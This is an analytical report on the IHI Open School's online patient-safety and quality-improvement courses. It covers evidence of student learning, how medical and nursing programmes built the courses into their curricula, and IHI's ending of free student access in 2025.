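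The widest official source is a questionnaire that the LCME sends to medical schools every year. The answers for 2017–18 to 2022–23 are in the AAMC's *Curriculum Reports*. In most of those years, schools ticked each topic they covered in at least one required course or clerkship, so a single lecture was enough, as it was in the LCME's 2007–08 survey. The published totals also include schools that offered a topic only as an elective. The AAMC publishes some reports from a newer survey, which has run since 2023, but reserves the data for curriculum deans on a password-protected system.

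None of these surveys covers nursing or pharmacy. For nursing, the nearest equivalent is the *Essentials*, a list of competencies for nursing degrees published by the American Association of Colleges of Nursing. IHI's *Content Alignment* describes the Open School's courses as "broadly aligned" with the list on topics such as patient safety and work between professions, though IHI says it did not design the courses to match it item by item. The list sets out what degrees should cover, but it doesn't show how many nursing students were taught these topics in class, or for how long.

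### A required class and a voluntary one

Between September 2008 and September 2010, the Open School probably reached fewer American medical students than the minority of US medical schools that taught safety themselves. The United States had about 125 medical schools when the Open School began, and a quarter had an explicit safety curriculum. If those schools each had 150 students in a year group and taught the curriculum once to every student, they would have taught roughly 4,700 medical students a year, or 9,400 over the two years. In the same period, 9,000 students and residents finished at least one Open School course, but they came from all the health professions and from many countries.

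The Open School later reached far more students than formal curricula in raw numbers. If the 45.6% of 2012 held for all 125 schools, formal curricula would have reached about 8,600 medical students a year, or some 69,000 in eight years. By some date before 2017, 238,000 students and residents had completed an Open School course. But this total covers every profession worldwide, and IHI has not published how many were American medical students. Some students also count towards both totals, because a school that assigns Open School modules can truthfully report in a survey that it has a patient safety curriculum.

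The amount of teaching also differed. A systematic review cited in *Patient safety and quality improvement education* found that published safety curricula in medical schools ran from 4 to 30 hours, mostly in the third year. The Basic Certificate, at 17.75 hours, is in the middle of that range. A single Open School course takes about 80 minutes on average, a third as long as the shortest curriculum in the review. A student who finished only one course is therefore not equivalent to a student who took even a short required class. In 2010, more than nine in ten of those who had finished a course had not finished the full set.

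Which students a programme reaches may matter as much as how many. Like New York Medical College, an osteopathic medical school in Texas requires all its third-year students to take safety training and an exam, according to an IHI press release (2022). Required classes include students who think the subject is a waste of time. Those students will also prescribe drugs and hand over patients, and a voluntary programme will not reach them unless a school assigns it.

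Volunteers are more likely to pay attention and to start a project afterwards. But they differ from their classmates, which makes it hard to learn about students in general by asking them. IHI surveyed 336 people who had registered with the Open School, in medicine, nursing, pharmacy and other fields. Becker's Hospital Review's *Survey* reports that nearly 90% thought it extremely important for their schools to provide training in patient safety. That is unsurprising, since they had already signed up for a patient safety programme. The 336 were also a tiny fraction of the tens of thousands who had registered within two years of the launch, and those who answered may have cared more than the rest.

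The same bias may affect another result. More than 60% of respondents said they had seen or made an error in patient care, and 43% ranked making a harmful or fatal error as their top worry about starting work. Students who have seen or made an error have good reason to look for a safety course, so their share among all students could well be lower.

On speaking up about errors, though, the bias probably makes the results look better than they should. Only half of the respondents were extremely likely to speak up about an error by a colleague or a superior, and classmates who were less interested in the courses are unlikely to do better. The main reasons respondents gave for hesitating were fear of being ostracised (31%), fear of poor treatment (27%) and uncertainty about what counts as an error (24%). PS 102 deals with the uncertainty, but the two fears depend on how the people around a student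 react.

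## What did students learn from it?

Students who took Open School courses within a larger programme, usually with workshops and a supervised project, became better at planning improvement projects on paper. How much the online courses contributed is uncertain, because most researchers evaluated a whole programme at once. These researchers also focused on quality improvement, so there is much less evidence about the patient safety courses.

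Researchers often sort the effects of training into the four levels of the Kirkpatrick model: learners' satisfaction, their knowledge and skills, their behaviour at work, and results (for patients, in health care). Success at one level does not guarantee success at the next. In the lipid trial that Linda Headrick took part in, doctors who did well on the test screened no more patients than their colleagues.

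### Knowledge

*Effectiveness of a quality improvement curriculum for medical students* (Tartaglia and Walker, 2015) compared two groups of fourth-year students at Ohio State University who were applying for residencies in internal medicine. Twenty-two had chosen an honours elective that included about 40 hours of quality improvement over nine months. They completed IHI's improvement courses, wrote a reflection on the work of the surgeon and author Atul Gawande, and attended two discussions with an expert. Each also worked with a faculty mentor on a project about a problem such as readmissions for heart failure. The 12 controls had only the school's standard teaching, which consisted of the Institute of Medicine's reports and a one-hour online module.

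Both groups took the Quality Improvement Knowledge Application Tool (QIKAT), a written test with three short cases. In Ohio the cases took place in an emergency department, an outpatient office and a dialysis unit. For each case, learners propose an aim for an improvement project, a way to measure it and a change to try. The marker gives up to two points for the aim, one for a good measure, one for a feasible change and one if the answers fit together, so the maximum for the three cases is 15.

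A case might describe an invented clinic where doctors examine the feet of only 40% of patients with diabetes. The aim "raise the share to 80% within 15 weeks" would probably earn both points for the aim, and "examine feet more often" one at most. The weekly share of patients examined would be a good measure, and asking patients to take off their shoes would be a feasible change. A student who suggested that change but measured blood sugar would lose the point for a good measure and the point for answers that fit together.

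The elective students averaged 11.73 points and the controls 6.17. The marker did not know which group a student belonged to, and the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. Tartaglia and Walker did not test students before the course because they feared that students would learn from the test. The elective students may therefore have been ahead from the start, although the two groups reported similar previous experience of quality improvement.

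Students who have learned the Model for Improvement also have an advantage on the QIKAT, because the test requires the same three things as the Model's three questions. A control student with a sensible idea for the dialysis unit could lose points for leaving out a number and a date. Learning to write a precise aim is a real gain, but some of the gap in scores probably reflects familiarity with the format.

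*Implementation and evaluation of an elective quality improvement curriculum for preclinical students* covers 57 medical and physician assistant students at Stanford University in 2017–18. The 27 who took the elective watched video tutorials, worked through online safety cases and could attend three 50-minute classes, which became compulsory in the last term. IHI's courses were optional, and 23 of the students also did a hospital project. Researchers tested the students before and after the teaching, and paid the other 30 to take the same tests without it.

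On the first of two ten-point quizzes, the elective students' scores rose from 6.2 to 8.2 while the controls' stayed at 5.6. On the second, the elective students' scores rose from 4.9 to 6.6 while the controls' rose from 3.7 to 4.0. These gains are good evidence that the elective taught its content, though only 22 of the 27 students completed both rounds.

The results on the revised QIKAT, which has a maximum of 27 points, are harder to interpret. The elective students scored 13.2 before and 13.0 after, while the controls fell from 14.0 to 11.4. The researchers inferred that the second set of cases was harder and that the elective had kept its students' scores from falling too. The controls, who had learned nothing new and were taking part for money, may instead have made less effort the second time. The two markers also agreed less on the second set.

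The longest series of scores comes from a paediatric residency at a children's hospital in Virginia. Port and Donnelly (2022) report in *Using QI Methodology to Improve a Program’s QI Curriculum* that residents averaged 50% on the revised QIKAT in 2014, before the residency formally taught quality improvement, and that the class graduating in 2020 averaged 94%. The 2020 figure covers only graduates, but the programme trains 13 residents a year, so the 35 it tested in 2014 must have included first- and second-year residents. The class of 2015, which averaged 64% after a year of lectures, is therefore a fairer starting point.

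The rise is large even from 64%. But residents took the test every year, so practice may have helped, and the curriculum's director, who also taught and coached them, marked the tests.

### Satisfaction and confidence

Most learners liked the teaching. In Virginia, 32 of the 34 residents who had completed all three years of the curriculum were satisfied with it. At the University of Florida's student-run clinics, 14 of the 15 students who answered a survey said they had enjoyed their improvement project. A school needs to know this when deciding whether to repeat a course, but satisfaction is weak evidence of learning.

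Researchers also asked learners to rate their own abilities. *Efficacy of quality improvement and patient safety workshops for students* (Shah, Goyal and colleagues, 2020) reports such ratings for 13 workshops that the Open School chapter at Baylor College of Medicine in Houston ran between 2015 and 2018. The student leaders used Open School courses to prepare, but attendees did not have to take any. Most workshops lasted an hour and taught one skill, such as running PDSA cycles, handing a patient over to another team or finding the root cause of an error. In one, students interviewed staff in a hospital emergency department and mapped how patients moved through it.

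The chapter collected complete surveys from 185 of 209 learners just before and just after the sessions. Their confidence in the skill rose by almost two points on a five-point scale. They also answered one to three knowledge questions, and the share of correct answers rose from 48% to 85% for PDSA cycles and from 26% to 96% for finding root causes. The smaller rise for handovers, from 80% to 91%, could be due to chance.

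The leaders wrote the questions themselves and never validated them, and students answered much the same questions twice within an hour or two. The results show that students learned the main point of a session, but not whether they remembered it a month later. Shah and colleagues classified the rise in confidence as behaviour, though nobody observed the students using the skills with patients.

Zahid, Khan and colleagues (2022), in *Science of quality improvement*, describe an internal medicine residency in Qatar that requires the five improvement courses from the Basic Certificate and a sixth Open School course on spreading a local improvement through a whole system. They surveyed 76 of the 80 residents at a two-day workshop in October 2020. On a three-point scale, the residents' confidence in running a project rose from 1.64 to 2.24, and their self-rated knowledge rose from 1.86 to 2.34.

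This survey assessed only the workshop. For the online courses, Zahid and colleagues report only that all the residents who started in 2019 had finished them. They treat completion as an objective sign of understanding, which gives it too much weight because students can retake the lesson quizzes.

The Florida students rated their own attitudes, knowledge and skills in quality improvement. *Integrating a quality improvement experiential platform into medical student education* reports an average total score of 187 for the 15 project members who replied and 149 for 43 students who had not taken part. However, 13 of the 15 also belonged to the medical school's patient safety and quality track, compared with 5 of the 43. Students on that track complete the Basic Certificate and meet to discuss each module. The track, or the interest that led students to join it, could explain much of the difference.

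Self-ratings can also miss gaps in skill that a test detects. In Ohio, the controls felt almost as comfortable writing a clear aim as the elective students did (3.00 and 3.32 on a four-point scale, a difference that could be due to chance). Yet they scored about half as many points on the QIKAT, which weights the aim most heavily. The largest gap in comfort was over PDSA cycles (1.58 for the controls and 3.32 for the elective students), perhaps because the controls realized they did not know the term.

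### Behaviour

Few researchers looked at what learners did at work. Port and Donnelly asked the Virginia residents how many safety problems they had reported and how many medical errors they had disclosed to patients. Graduating residents averaged two to five reports each in both 2017 and 2020, while disclosures rose from about one per resident to between two and four. The rise matters because fear often keeps junior staff quiet about errors. But the numbers are self-reported, and the hospital may have changed in other ways during those three years.

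The residents also ran better projects. In 2015, three of ten projects completed at least two PDSA cycles, and by 2018 all projects did. The programme had cut the number of projects to three or four a year, so that residents worked in groups and the director had time to coach each project. Port and Donnelly think this change may have done the most to improve the projects. If they are right, the residents improved mainly because they had more help.

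*Interprofessional Team Performance in Pediatric Settings* (Napolitano, Buzalko and colleagues, 2025) reports how trained students judged the teams around them. Between 2016 and 2018, third-year students at one US medical school had to take six Open School improvement courses at the start of their paediatric rotation. They also took TeamSTEPPS, an American teamwork training programme. Of 251 students, 183 then handed in a card with a rating of a hospital team and a short reflection.

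Many of the reflections are perceptive. One student saw a task go undone because everyone on the team expected someone else to do it. Another proposed ending each patient presentation on ward rounds with an open question about quality improvement, and described this as a change of both process and culture. The Open School teaches that distinction, but the card's prompts also mentioned both, so the student did not have to remember the terms. Only trained students filled in cards, and only after the courses, so they may have been just as observant before.

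There is even less evidence from after graduation. In 2019 the Virginia programme emailed 49 former residents, and 12 of them reported a total of 14 further improvement projects. One had gone on to a fellowship in the subject.

The Knowledge and Skills Exchange, a society at the University of Birmingham in England, gives some idea of what a student group might add over several years. It was not an Open School chapter, but it resembled one. Students from several health professions ran it with faculty support and organised workshops, case discussions, volunteering and team-building weekends. For *Participation in a pre-registration student interprofessional education (IPE) society*, Hirsch, Audet and colleagues (2025) interviewed eight former members who had been in practice for two to five years.

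The former members said the society had made them better at talking to other professions and more willing to ask for help. A nurse who had learned about the hospital chaplaincy through the society recalled referring a struggling patient to it. Several members credited the time they had spent together. A dentist said a two-week placement was too short to give much insight, unlike a couple of years of working with the same people. If this is right, a chapter that meets for years may teach things that an online course or a single workshop cannot.

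But all eight had served on the society's committee, for between six months and three years. People who volunteer to run such a society probably already like working with other professions. The interviewers were current committee members, who had reason to hope that the society was worthwhile. The interviews are therefore a better guide to what chapter leaders might gain than to what a student might gain from one lunchtime workshop.

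### Results for patients

Two of the programmes reported results for patients, both from learners' projects. In Virginia, five clinical projects measured an outcome that mattered directly to patients, and three of them improved it. Eleven of 16 projects improved a process of care. The projects had no comparison groups, and five with patient outcomes are too few to judge a curriculum by.

In Florida, student teams at four free clinics tried to shorten visits. They ran 18 PDSA cycles in nine months, and the median visit fell 10%, from 125.3 minutes to 112.7. The run chart showed a shift of the kind students learn to look for in QI 104. The chart left out 12 weeks in which at least one clinic had no data, and without an outside clinic for comparison, it cannot show why visits became shorter. Patients may well welcome the time saved, but shorter visits are not evidence of better health.

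### How much did the online courses contribute?

Only some of these programmes required the courses, and none relied on them alone.

| Study | Use of Open School courses | Other teaching | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tartaglia and Walker | Improvement courses required | Reflective writing, two discussions, mentored project | 12 students with standard teaching |
| *Implementation and evaluation of an elective quality improvement curriculum for preclinical students* | Optional | Videos, online cases, three classes, a mentor, optional project | 30 paid students |
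| Shah and colleagues | Student leaders used them to prepare | Hands-on workshops | Same learners before the workshop |
| Zahid and colleagues | Six courses required | Two-day workshop, lectures, projects | Same residents before the workshop |
| Port and Donnelly | Improvement courses required from 2015 | Workshops, personal project, coached group project | Earlier residents |
| *Integrating a quality improvement experiential platform into medical student education* | Basic Certificate encouraged | Coaching, short emailed lessons, clinic project | 43 students outside the project |
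| Napolitano and colleagues | Six courses required | Teamwork training | None |

The Ohio controls missed the discussions, the writing and the project as well as the Open School courses, so the difference of more than five points can't be attributed to the courses alone. At about 80 minutes each, IHI's six introductory improvement courses would have taken eight of the 40 hours. To measure their effect, researchers would need a group that took only the courses, or one that did everything except the courses.

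One comparison suggests that the other 32 hours mattered a good deal. Tartaglia and Walker point out that their students' average was close to the 11.4 that residents on another programme scored after their own teaching. The residents' result was published in 2004, four years before the Open School began, so they reached almost the same score without it. But the residents were further on in their training, and different people marked their tests, so the comparison is only weak evidence.

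The scores from Virginia fit the same pattern. The programme replaced its lectures with Open School courses in 2015 and added workshops later that year. The next class to graduate averaged 67%, barely above the previous class's 64%. The average jumped to 89% in 2017, for the first class to have had three years of teaching. Each average comes from only five to nine graduating residents, so one or two people could have changed it noticeably.

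Before the residency programme used the courses, residents who missed a lecture could not follow the next one. The courses let everyone learn the basics before a workshop. Residents told the programme that they found the courses useful.

Stanford's students were less enthusiastic. At the end, they rated the importance of the hospital project 4.5 out of 5 and of meetings with their project mentor 4.3, but were neutral about IHI's courses. The courses were optional, so some of these students may have barely used them. Two students said the courses took a lot of time, and one of them would have liked them to be part of a course for credit.

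*Virtual adaptation of traditional healthcare quality improvement training in response to COVID-19* summarises a study of 64 nursing students that compared online modules alone with online modules plus a flipped classroom, in which students prepare at home and use class time to apply what they have read. Students who also had the flipped classroom gained more knowledge of quality improvement. The modules may not have been IHI's, but the result fits the pattern in Ohio and Virginia.

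Online teaching can work by itself. In *Effects of a case-based interactive e-learning course on knowledge and attitudes*, third-year medical students took a patient-safety course unrelated to IHI. Among the 224 of 321 students who took a knowledge test both before and after the course, the average score rose from 36% to 76%, though there was no control group. Open School courses may well teach as much, but it would take a similar test to show it.

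*Knowledge and attitudes of RN to BSN students* (2016) comes closest to testing IHI's safety teaching. The students were registered nurses studying for a bachelor's degree who took a safety course that used IHI's modules. Their attitudes improved on every dimension, and the gains were statistically significant on four, including teamwork and the patient's role in error. However, the modules were only part of the course, and the researchers followed a single group.

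### Volunteers and controls

Volunteers tend to be keener than their classmates, so they may learn more from the same teaching or write fuller answers on a test. Either would make a course look more effective than it is.

A pretest removes only part of this bias. Stanford's two groups began with similar scores on the revised QIKAT but may still have differed in how much they wanted to learn. Nearly all the elective students were first-year medical students, while more than a third of the controls were training as physician assistants and more than half were in their second year. Baylor's workshops drew only about a fifth of the students in a given year, and Shah and colleagues acknowledge that those who came may already have been interested.

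The studies in Ohio, Stanford and Florida had control groups but relied on volunteers. The programmes in Virginia and Qatar avoided this problem by requiring every resident to take the course, as did the school where Napolitano and colleagues worked, but that left no control group.

Randomly assigning students to a course would remove both difficulties, and researchers had done this before the Open School existed. *Implementation and evaluation of an elective quality improvement curriculum for preclinical students* cites a 2007 trial in which first-year medical students took a seven-month quality improvement course and scored higher on knowledge than a randomly chosen control group. Their medical school then dropped the course because students and faculty worried about the time it took.

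## How did schools bring the courses into their degree programmes?

Lecturers who wanted to use the Open School's courses faced the same shortage of time. IHI had already written the lessons, but students still needed about 80 minutes for each course, though many lecturers found room for them. Around the winter of 2009–10, Jill Duncan said in *IHI program building foundation for more quality-conscious providers* that IHI had first aimed the programme at students. The most interesting development since then, she said, was the number of faculty members who were adding the material to their own courses and sharing it with colleagues.

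In 2016 IHI surveyed hundreds of these lecturers in 16 countries. Madigosky and colleagues used the replies and some interviews to write their 2017 faculty guide. They define curriculum integration as the "intentional inclusion" of one or more Open School courses in a broader education. This covers anything from one lesson set as homework to a requirement that runs through a whole degree. A lecturer can set a lesson almost alone, but a degree-wide requirement needs the agreement of everyone who runs the programme. Madigosky and colleagues chose which examples to print and did not report how many respondents taught in each way, so the guide does not show which was most common.

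### Inside one class

The simplest route was to add a course, or a single lesson, to an existing class. A lecturer on maternal health, for example, could assign a course on person- and family-centred care and relate it to the care of pregnant women. Medical students at the University of Colorado took PS 105 to prepare for the panel on adverse events. They also took PS 104, on teamwork, then attended a lecture on the subject and shadowed teams in local hospitals. At East Carolina University, students took a course on shadowing, PFC 201, before spending half a day following patients and their families from one part of their care to the next.

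Nem-Yun Boo, who taught at Universiti Tunku Abdul Rahman in Malaysia, had students take the courses alone and then present what they had learned. The presentations showed which points students had missed, so Boo could clear them up. Other lecturers required much less. Indiana University's *Course Syllabus* for a family medicine elective lists IHI's certificate as an optional "additional learning opportunity".

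A lecturer could also create a new class from the courses. By 2017 the catalogue had more than 80 lessons, so a lecturer could fill a class without writing much new material. The people who ran the degree then had to decide what the class would count towards. The University of British Columbia (UBC) in Vancouver did something similar when it agreed to give elective credit for the Basic Certificate.

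A timetabled class gives students time to work together, which the courses alone do not. In Terry Jones's nursing class at the University of Texas at Austin, teams planned a project to solve an invented problem. They wrote a charter, set aims and decided what to measure. Jones had students rate their own knowledge at the beginning and end of the class to gauge their progress.

### A requirement to finish alone

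Some programmes required the courses but gave no class time for them. CMH, a US health system that trains residents, requires new doctors to earn the Basic Certificate before they begin internship, the first year of residency. According to CMH's *Quality Improvement Patient Safety*, they must send the certificate to their programme coordinator, and they have lectures and further activities after they start. Zahid and colleagues report that residents in the internal medicine programme in Qatar have two years to finish their six courses.

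IHI sold schools a Team Tracking Tool to help them manage such requirements. It listed who had finished each course and their lesson quiz scores, so a lecturer did not have to collect certificates.

Madigosky and colleagues acknowledge that students learn less deeply from the courses alone than when lecturers teach alongside them. They recommend using the courses alone as a "good place to start" for schools that cannot yet put much time or money into the subject, which assumes that those schools will do more later. On its page for universities, IHI describes a fuller arrangement in which institutions combine the certificate with classroom teaching and practical work.

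### A sequence within a year or across several

A programme with more time could arrange the courses in a planned order. Madigosky and colleagues call spreading them over a single year *horizontal integration*. According to UF College of Medicine – Jacksonville's *IHI Basic Certificate +3*, the year there begins with an orientation in June, followed by lectures and simulations from September to November. Trainees practise a root cause analysis, an investigation of why something went wrong, between January and April, and have a last simulation in May. They must also complete the Basic Certificate and three further courses.

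*Vertical integration* spreads the teaching over several years. Port and Donnelly write that first-year residents in the Virginia paediatric residency take the online modules and attend seven to ten 50-minute workshops, then try the method on a small personal project. In the second and third years, they run group projects with colleagues from other professions. Each resident also investigates a real safety event involving one of the residents' patients and presents the findings at a quarterly conference.

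At Boston Medical Center, all first-year residents take a selection of the courses, and internal medicine residents join a quality or safety project in their second year. Residents who want further training complete the Basic Certificate and spend three weeks at the VA Boston Healthcare System, which treats veterans, with time set aside for improvement work. They also lead one-hour lunch sessions in which small groups work out the causes of a case and propose changes. Two chief residents supervise the sessions and take the proposals to managers, who often act on them, according to Madigosky and colleagues.

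The fullest account of how a school moved from encouraging the courses to requiring them comes from a Scottish nursing school. The Council of Deans of Health, which represents UK university health faculties, published the account without naming the university, but the school's students had belonged to the Open School's Dundee chapter since 2009. At first the school only encouraged students to take the courses. In 2010 the Scottish Government published a strategy for health care quality, and at about the same time the school began designing a new degree. Students who had already taken the courses rated them very highly, so the school decided to require them.

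From September 2011, the school had its adult, mental health and children's nursing students take 17 courses in a module that ran through all three years of the degree. Lecturers added lectures and tutorials on the same subjects. Students recorded their courses in a portfolio, which staff assessed, and every student was to earn the Basic Certificate by the end. From September 2013, interested final-year students could also do IHI's practicum during a hospital or community placement, with one adviser from the placement and one from the school. The practicum project counted towards their marks.

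The school surveyed students after the first-year part of the module. Of those who replied, 84% found the courses informative, 86% said their knowledge had improved and 91% thought the academic level was "just right". The school did not say how many replied. Staff also noticed in tutorials that students knew more and applied their knowledge better, but they described this evidence as anecdotal.

The University of Stirling's nursing degree, with more than 600 completed projects, included both the certificate and the practicum. In *An evaluation of methods used to teach quality improvement*, Stirling researchers Armstrong, Lauder and Shepherd (2015) announced a systematic review to help schools design their nursing curricula. They noted that there was little evidence on what such teaching achieved for student nurses.

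### Fitting projects to the time students have

Projects were harder to fit in than online courses because students and residents change wards every few weeks. IHI gave lecturers three models, which Madigosky and colleagues reprinted.

| | Team-based | Unit-based | Systems-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | A ward team of doctors, students, a nurse, a pharmacist and a social worker | Four to six trainees who rotate through one unit | Six to eight trainees who rotate through many units |
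| How long it lasts | Two weeks to two months | Usually two to six months | Several months to a year or more |
| How the problem is chosen | By what the team feels needs fixing | By the unit's priorities | By the hospital's priorities |
| Example | Removing urinary catheters as soon as patients can do without them | Giving children with asthma a care plan when they go home | Getting pain relief sooner to patients with sickle cell disease in the emergency department |
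| A drawback | Permanent staff tire of a new aim every month | Trainees may not care about the problem | Momentum is hard to keep up |

The shortest model gives trainees the most choice but the least time to find out whether a change worked, because a ward may see only a few patients with the relevant condition in two weeks. The invented clinic that improved its foot examinations needed 15 weeks, eight of them to establish its starting point, so its project would fit the unit-based model better.

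Some schools sent students to places that wanted help. At Frontier Nursing University, students learn the basics from the online courses, then take the practicum while running their first projects in local hospitals and rural clinics. Diana Jolles, who leads the teaching, told Madigosky and colleagues that students mastered the content better this way and that many partner organisations had praised the students' skills.

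### What chapters did

Students in some chapters began by finding out what their schools already taught. In April 2009 IHI asked students and faculty to look for quality improvement and patient safety in their own curricula. IHI Open School's *Chapter Challenge* (2009) includes answers from nine schools, six in the United States and one each in Scotland, Norway and Mexico. Students and residents sent in six of the answers, and faculty members sent in three.

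Duke University required its medical students to take a week-long course on patient safety between their first two clerkships and to complete an improvement project in family medicine. The University of Oslo also required courses related to quality but made projects optional. At the University of Dundee, medical students heard from a hospital's chief operating officer, an airline pilot and a patient advocate who worked with the World Health Organization. Monterrey, in Mexico, had a three-year residency devoted to improving the quality of care.

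The nine schools are a poor sample because each had an interested student or lecturer, and IHI said its search was not exhaustive. Their answers still help explain why surveys of the period disagreed so much about how many schools taught the subject. At Thomas Jefferson University, for example, it was taught in classes on health policy, pharmacy practice and radiology, in two dedicated courses, and on a special day between clerkships, so a clerkship director could easily have missed most of it.

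At UBC, the chapter's leaders went on to change what the university offered. With help from faculty advisers, they started the campaign that won elective credit for the Basic Certificate. They also designed a practicum with the Vancouver Coastal Health Authority, the public body that runs the area's hospitals. IHI UBC's *The Quality Improvement Practicum Program* (2014) gives the timetable:

- Before the first meeting, students took QI 101, 102 and 103, which came to three and three-quarter hours.
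- In the first half of January, they met the "QI champion" for their project and signed an agreement on how they would work together.
- By early February, they submitted a charter and a cause-and-effect diagram to IHI.
- They finished one PDSA cycle by the end of February and a second by the end of March.

Students wrote their report at the end and had opportunities to present it to health authority staff. Longer projects could run until August. Not all students earned credit for the practicum. UBC told business students in a 2014 notice, *Vancouver Coastal Health Authority not for credit opportunity*, that it would not count towards their MBA.

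The chapter was still part of doctors' training more than ten years later. In June 2025, UBC's (2025) list of improvement training directed residents to the chapter's web page for the first level, or to their health authority for an access code.

Medical and nursing students founded Duke's Open School chapter in January 2009, according to Fuqua School of Business' *QISP*, a business student's account. The chapter runs the Quality & Innovation Scholars Program, which matches students with Duke's doctors and managers. Students apply for a place and work on a project for six months. Duke University's *About QISP* describes Open School modules as the program's "formalized curriculum". The program also includes discussions led by faculty members.

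Duke University's *Past QISP Projects* lists fifteen scholars for 2014–15: six medical students, four business students, four public policy students and one nursing student. One project that year aimed to cut unnecessary laboratory tests for patients with a fever. The scheme was small compared with the chapter, which had more than 500 students from six schools, according to Duke IHI (2018). The chapter's talks and workshops drew 40 to 70 people each, so even at one of IHI's model chapters most students took part less intensively than the scholars did.

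Georgetown University's chapter worked mainly through the university hospital. By December 2011 it had eight projects there, though some had barely begun, according to IHI Open School (2011). One team tried to reduce bloodstream infections from central lines, the tubes that doctors place in large veins. The hospital's leaders chose the units for the team's pilot, and after early success the team began expanding to others. Georgetown was also one of 20 sites that tested the practicum for IHI.

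The Baylor chapter in Houston taught students through its own workshops. Shah and colleagues report that only 19.5% of the learners surveyed at these workshops had previously received formal instruction in the topics. The University of South Carolina School of Medicine required every student to attend at least one chapter meeting.

### Persuading colleagues and accreditors

A lecturer who wanted a whole programme to adopt the courses had to win over colleagues. Madigosky and colleagues warned that some faculty would not want to add the courses to a full curriculum in any form. Connie Boerst, the president of Bellin College in Wisconsin, changed the minds of colleagues who had suspected the courses were "busy work" by going through one of them page by page at a faculty meeting.

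Too few lecturers knew the subject well enough to teach it. To deal with this, East Carolina University required its own teachers in a year-long fellowship, the Teachers of Quality Academy, to earn the Basic Certificate, complete an improvement project and present it at an annual symposium. IHI offered seven courses for the faculty who train residents.

Madigosky and colleagues recommended using accreditors' requirements to persuade deans and programme directors. A lecturer could compare the requirements with IHI's course summaries, show where the curriculum fell short, and propose courses to fill the gaps. For residencies, they suggested citing the Clinical Learning Environment Review, in which the ACGME visits teaching hospitals to see how residents take part in quality and safety work. CMH gives the same review as a reason for requiring the certificate. The medical school where Napolitano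 and colleagues worked assigned the IHI modules to meet its own goal of having clerkships cover more about how health systems work.

IHI has since done much of the comparison for schools, in tables that match most of its courses to the ACGME's six competencies and the nursing *Essentials*. Each entry briefly describes what the course contributes. QI 103, on PDSA cycles, has entries only for the two competencies that concern improving one's own practice and working within a larger system. PS 105, on responding to adverse events, has entries for five of the six, including "disclosure and apology" for communication and "ethical response to harm" for professionalism. The nursing tables are longer because the *Essentials* has ten domains and eight further concepts that cut across them.

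A nursing school that has to show where it teaches quality and safety, the fifth domain, could use the table to pick a few courses and keep the completion records as evidence. But an entry in the table means only that the course deals with the topic, so the school still has to judge whether an hour or so online is enough to make a student competent in it. The Scottish nursing school did its own matching, organising students' portfolios by the domains of the NHS Knowledge and Skills Framework, which sets out what the health service expects its staff to know and do, so that graduates could show the portfolios to employers.

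### How many institutions used the courses?

IHI's two totals for 2017 are inconsistent. In the faculty guide, Madigosky and colleagues wrote that more than 1,000 universities and hospitals had used the courses "in some capacity". In their post for the Harvard Macy Institute about the same guide, they wrote that more than 1,500 had integrated them into curricula and training programmes. Integration is a stricter test than use in some capacity, so the second total should be smaller. IHI may have updated its count, but Madigosky and colleagues don't mention an update in either text. Both totals include hospitals that trained their own staff, so the number of universities and colleges was lower than either.

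It is even less clear how many schools required the courses. Madigosky and colleagues gave no number, and IHI would have struggled to find one, because a lecturer could require the free courses without telling IHI. Only schools that paid for the tracking tool had to identify themselves. IHI announced that students could no longer register for free accounts from 1 May 2025. Schools can now buy a group subscription to use the courses in their curriculum, at $25 per user, which includes slides, assignments, exams and reports on students' progress. IHI can therefore count the schools that pay, but a subscription does not show whether a school requires the courses or only offers them.

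## Why did free student access end in 2025?

IHI blamed the change on the rising cost of technology and infrastructure. For years it had met its costs partly by selling subscriptions to health care workers. From 1 May 2025 it also expected universities to pay for their students, including universities that had required the free courses.

### Who paid before 2025

Madigosky and colleagues explained in 2017 that IHI sold subscriptions to professionals so that it could give free access to people still in training. The subscriptions came with continuing education credits. An undated IHI page from the free years listed a price of $349 a year for professionals, who could try three courses before buying, and free access for students and faculty.

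Hospitals also bought places for their staff. At a conference in Doha in May 2013, Hamad Medical Corporation, the main public health care provider in Qatar, announced that its employees would get the courses free, according to a press release on Zawya (2013), a business news site. Hamad Medical Corporation's *IHI Open School Online Courses* describes 1,000 places a year, each valid for 12 months, which a "lead" in each hospital or department hands out. It does not give the price Hamad pays. At $349 each, 1,000 places would cost $349,000 a year, though a buyer of that size would expect a large discount.

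The partnership later expanded beyond buying places. In December 2024, Hamad Medical Corporation (2024) announced that it and IHI were offering the courses in Arabic for the first time, to health care staff across Qatar.

Grants paid for some related work. The Macy Foundation supported IHI and six medical and nursing schools in teaching medical and nursing students together, a project described in the foundation's *Retooling for Quality and Safety*. The schools counted 1,374 "student encounters" in classrooms, simulation centres and clinics in one academic year. That money went to teaching inside the schools. Madigosky and colleagues name no founding donor in their short history of the Open School.

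This funding model depended on the ratio of professionals to students. If professionals completed about one course in seven, each course they took had to help support about six others. Student numbers also grew, from more than 135,000 in May 2013, according to the release on Zawya, to more than 550,000 students and residents by 2017.

### How IHI withdrew free access

IHI had already cut back free access once, in August 2023, when it upgraded the Open School's software and limited free student accounts to the 13 courses of the Basic Certificate. Students had to pay for anything more advanced, although by February 2024 IHI was selling them single courses at a discount. Lecturers, deans and administrators lost their free accounts altogether. In 2017 Madigosky and colleagues had advised lecturers to review as many courses as they could before choosing what to assign, because the courses were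 free. After the upgrade, lecturers needed a subscription to do that.

IHI also warned students on an undated help page that open access was "not perpetual". This may only have meant that each student's access would end at graduation, since the same page covers enrolment checks.

In August 2024, IHI was still inviting students to an online introduction for the new academic year. That autumn, it began telling institutions about the change to free student access. By November, it had added a note to its university price list that the offer was "changing soon", but it still listed free courses on the Open School's front page. By February 2025, it had put the end date on the student sign-up page.

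On 1 April IHI posted a notice giving students until 30 April to finish their courses, and refused all requests for extensions. Students could still download certificates they had earned, but they needed a paid subscription to reopen a course, even one they had completed. A student who started on 1 April could have earned the Basic Certificate by the deadline by studying about four hours a week.

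Schools had longer to prepare than their students did. Institutions that heard in the autumn had about six months' notice, and because the free accounts closed near the end of the American school year, most would not need to pay for access until the following academic year. Students relied partly on their schools for the news, and IHI told those who had not heard from their faculty or institution to ask them about it.

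### Was cost the reason?

In the notice, IHI said that it had launched the Open School for students with little access to teaching in quality and safety. It said that after 17 years of free courses, rising technology and infrastructure costs had made the programme hard to sustain. IHI gave no figures, so outsiders can't check how much costs had risen or how far professionals' subscriptions fell short of covering them.

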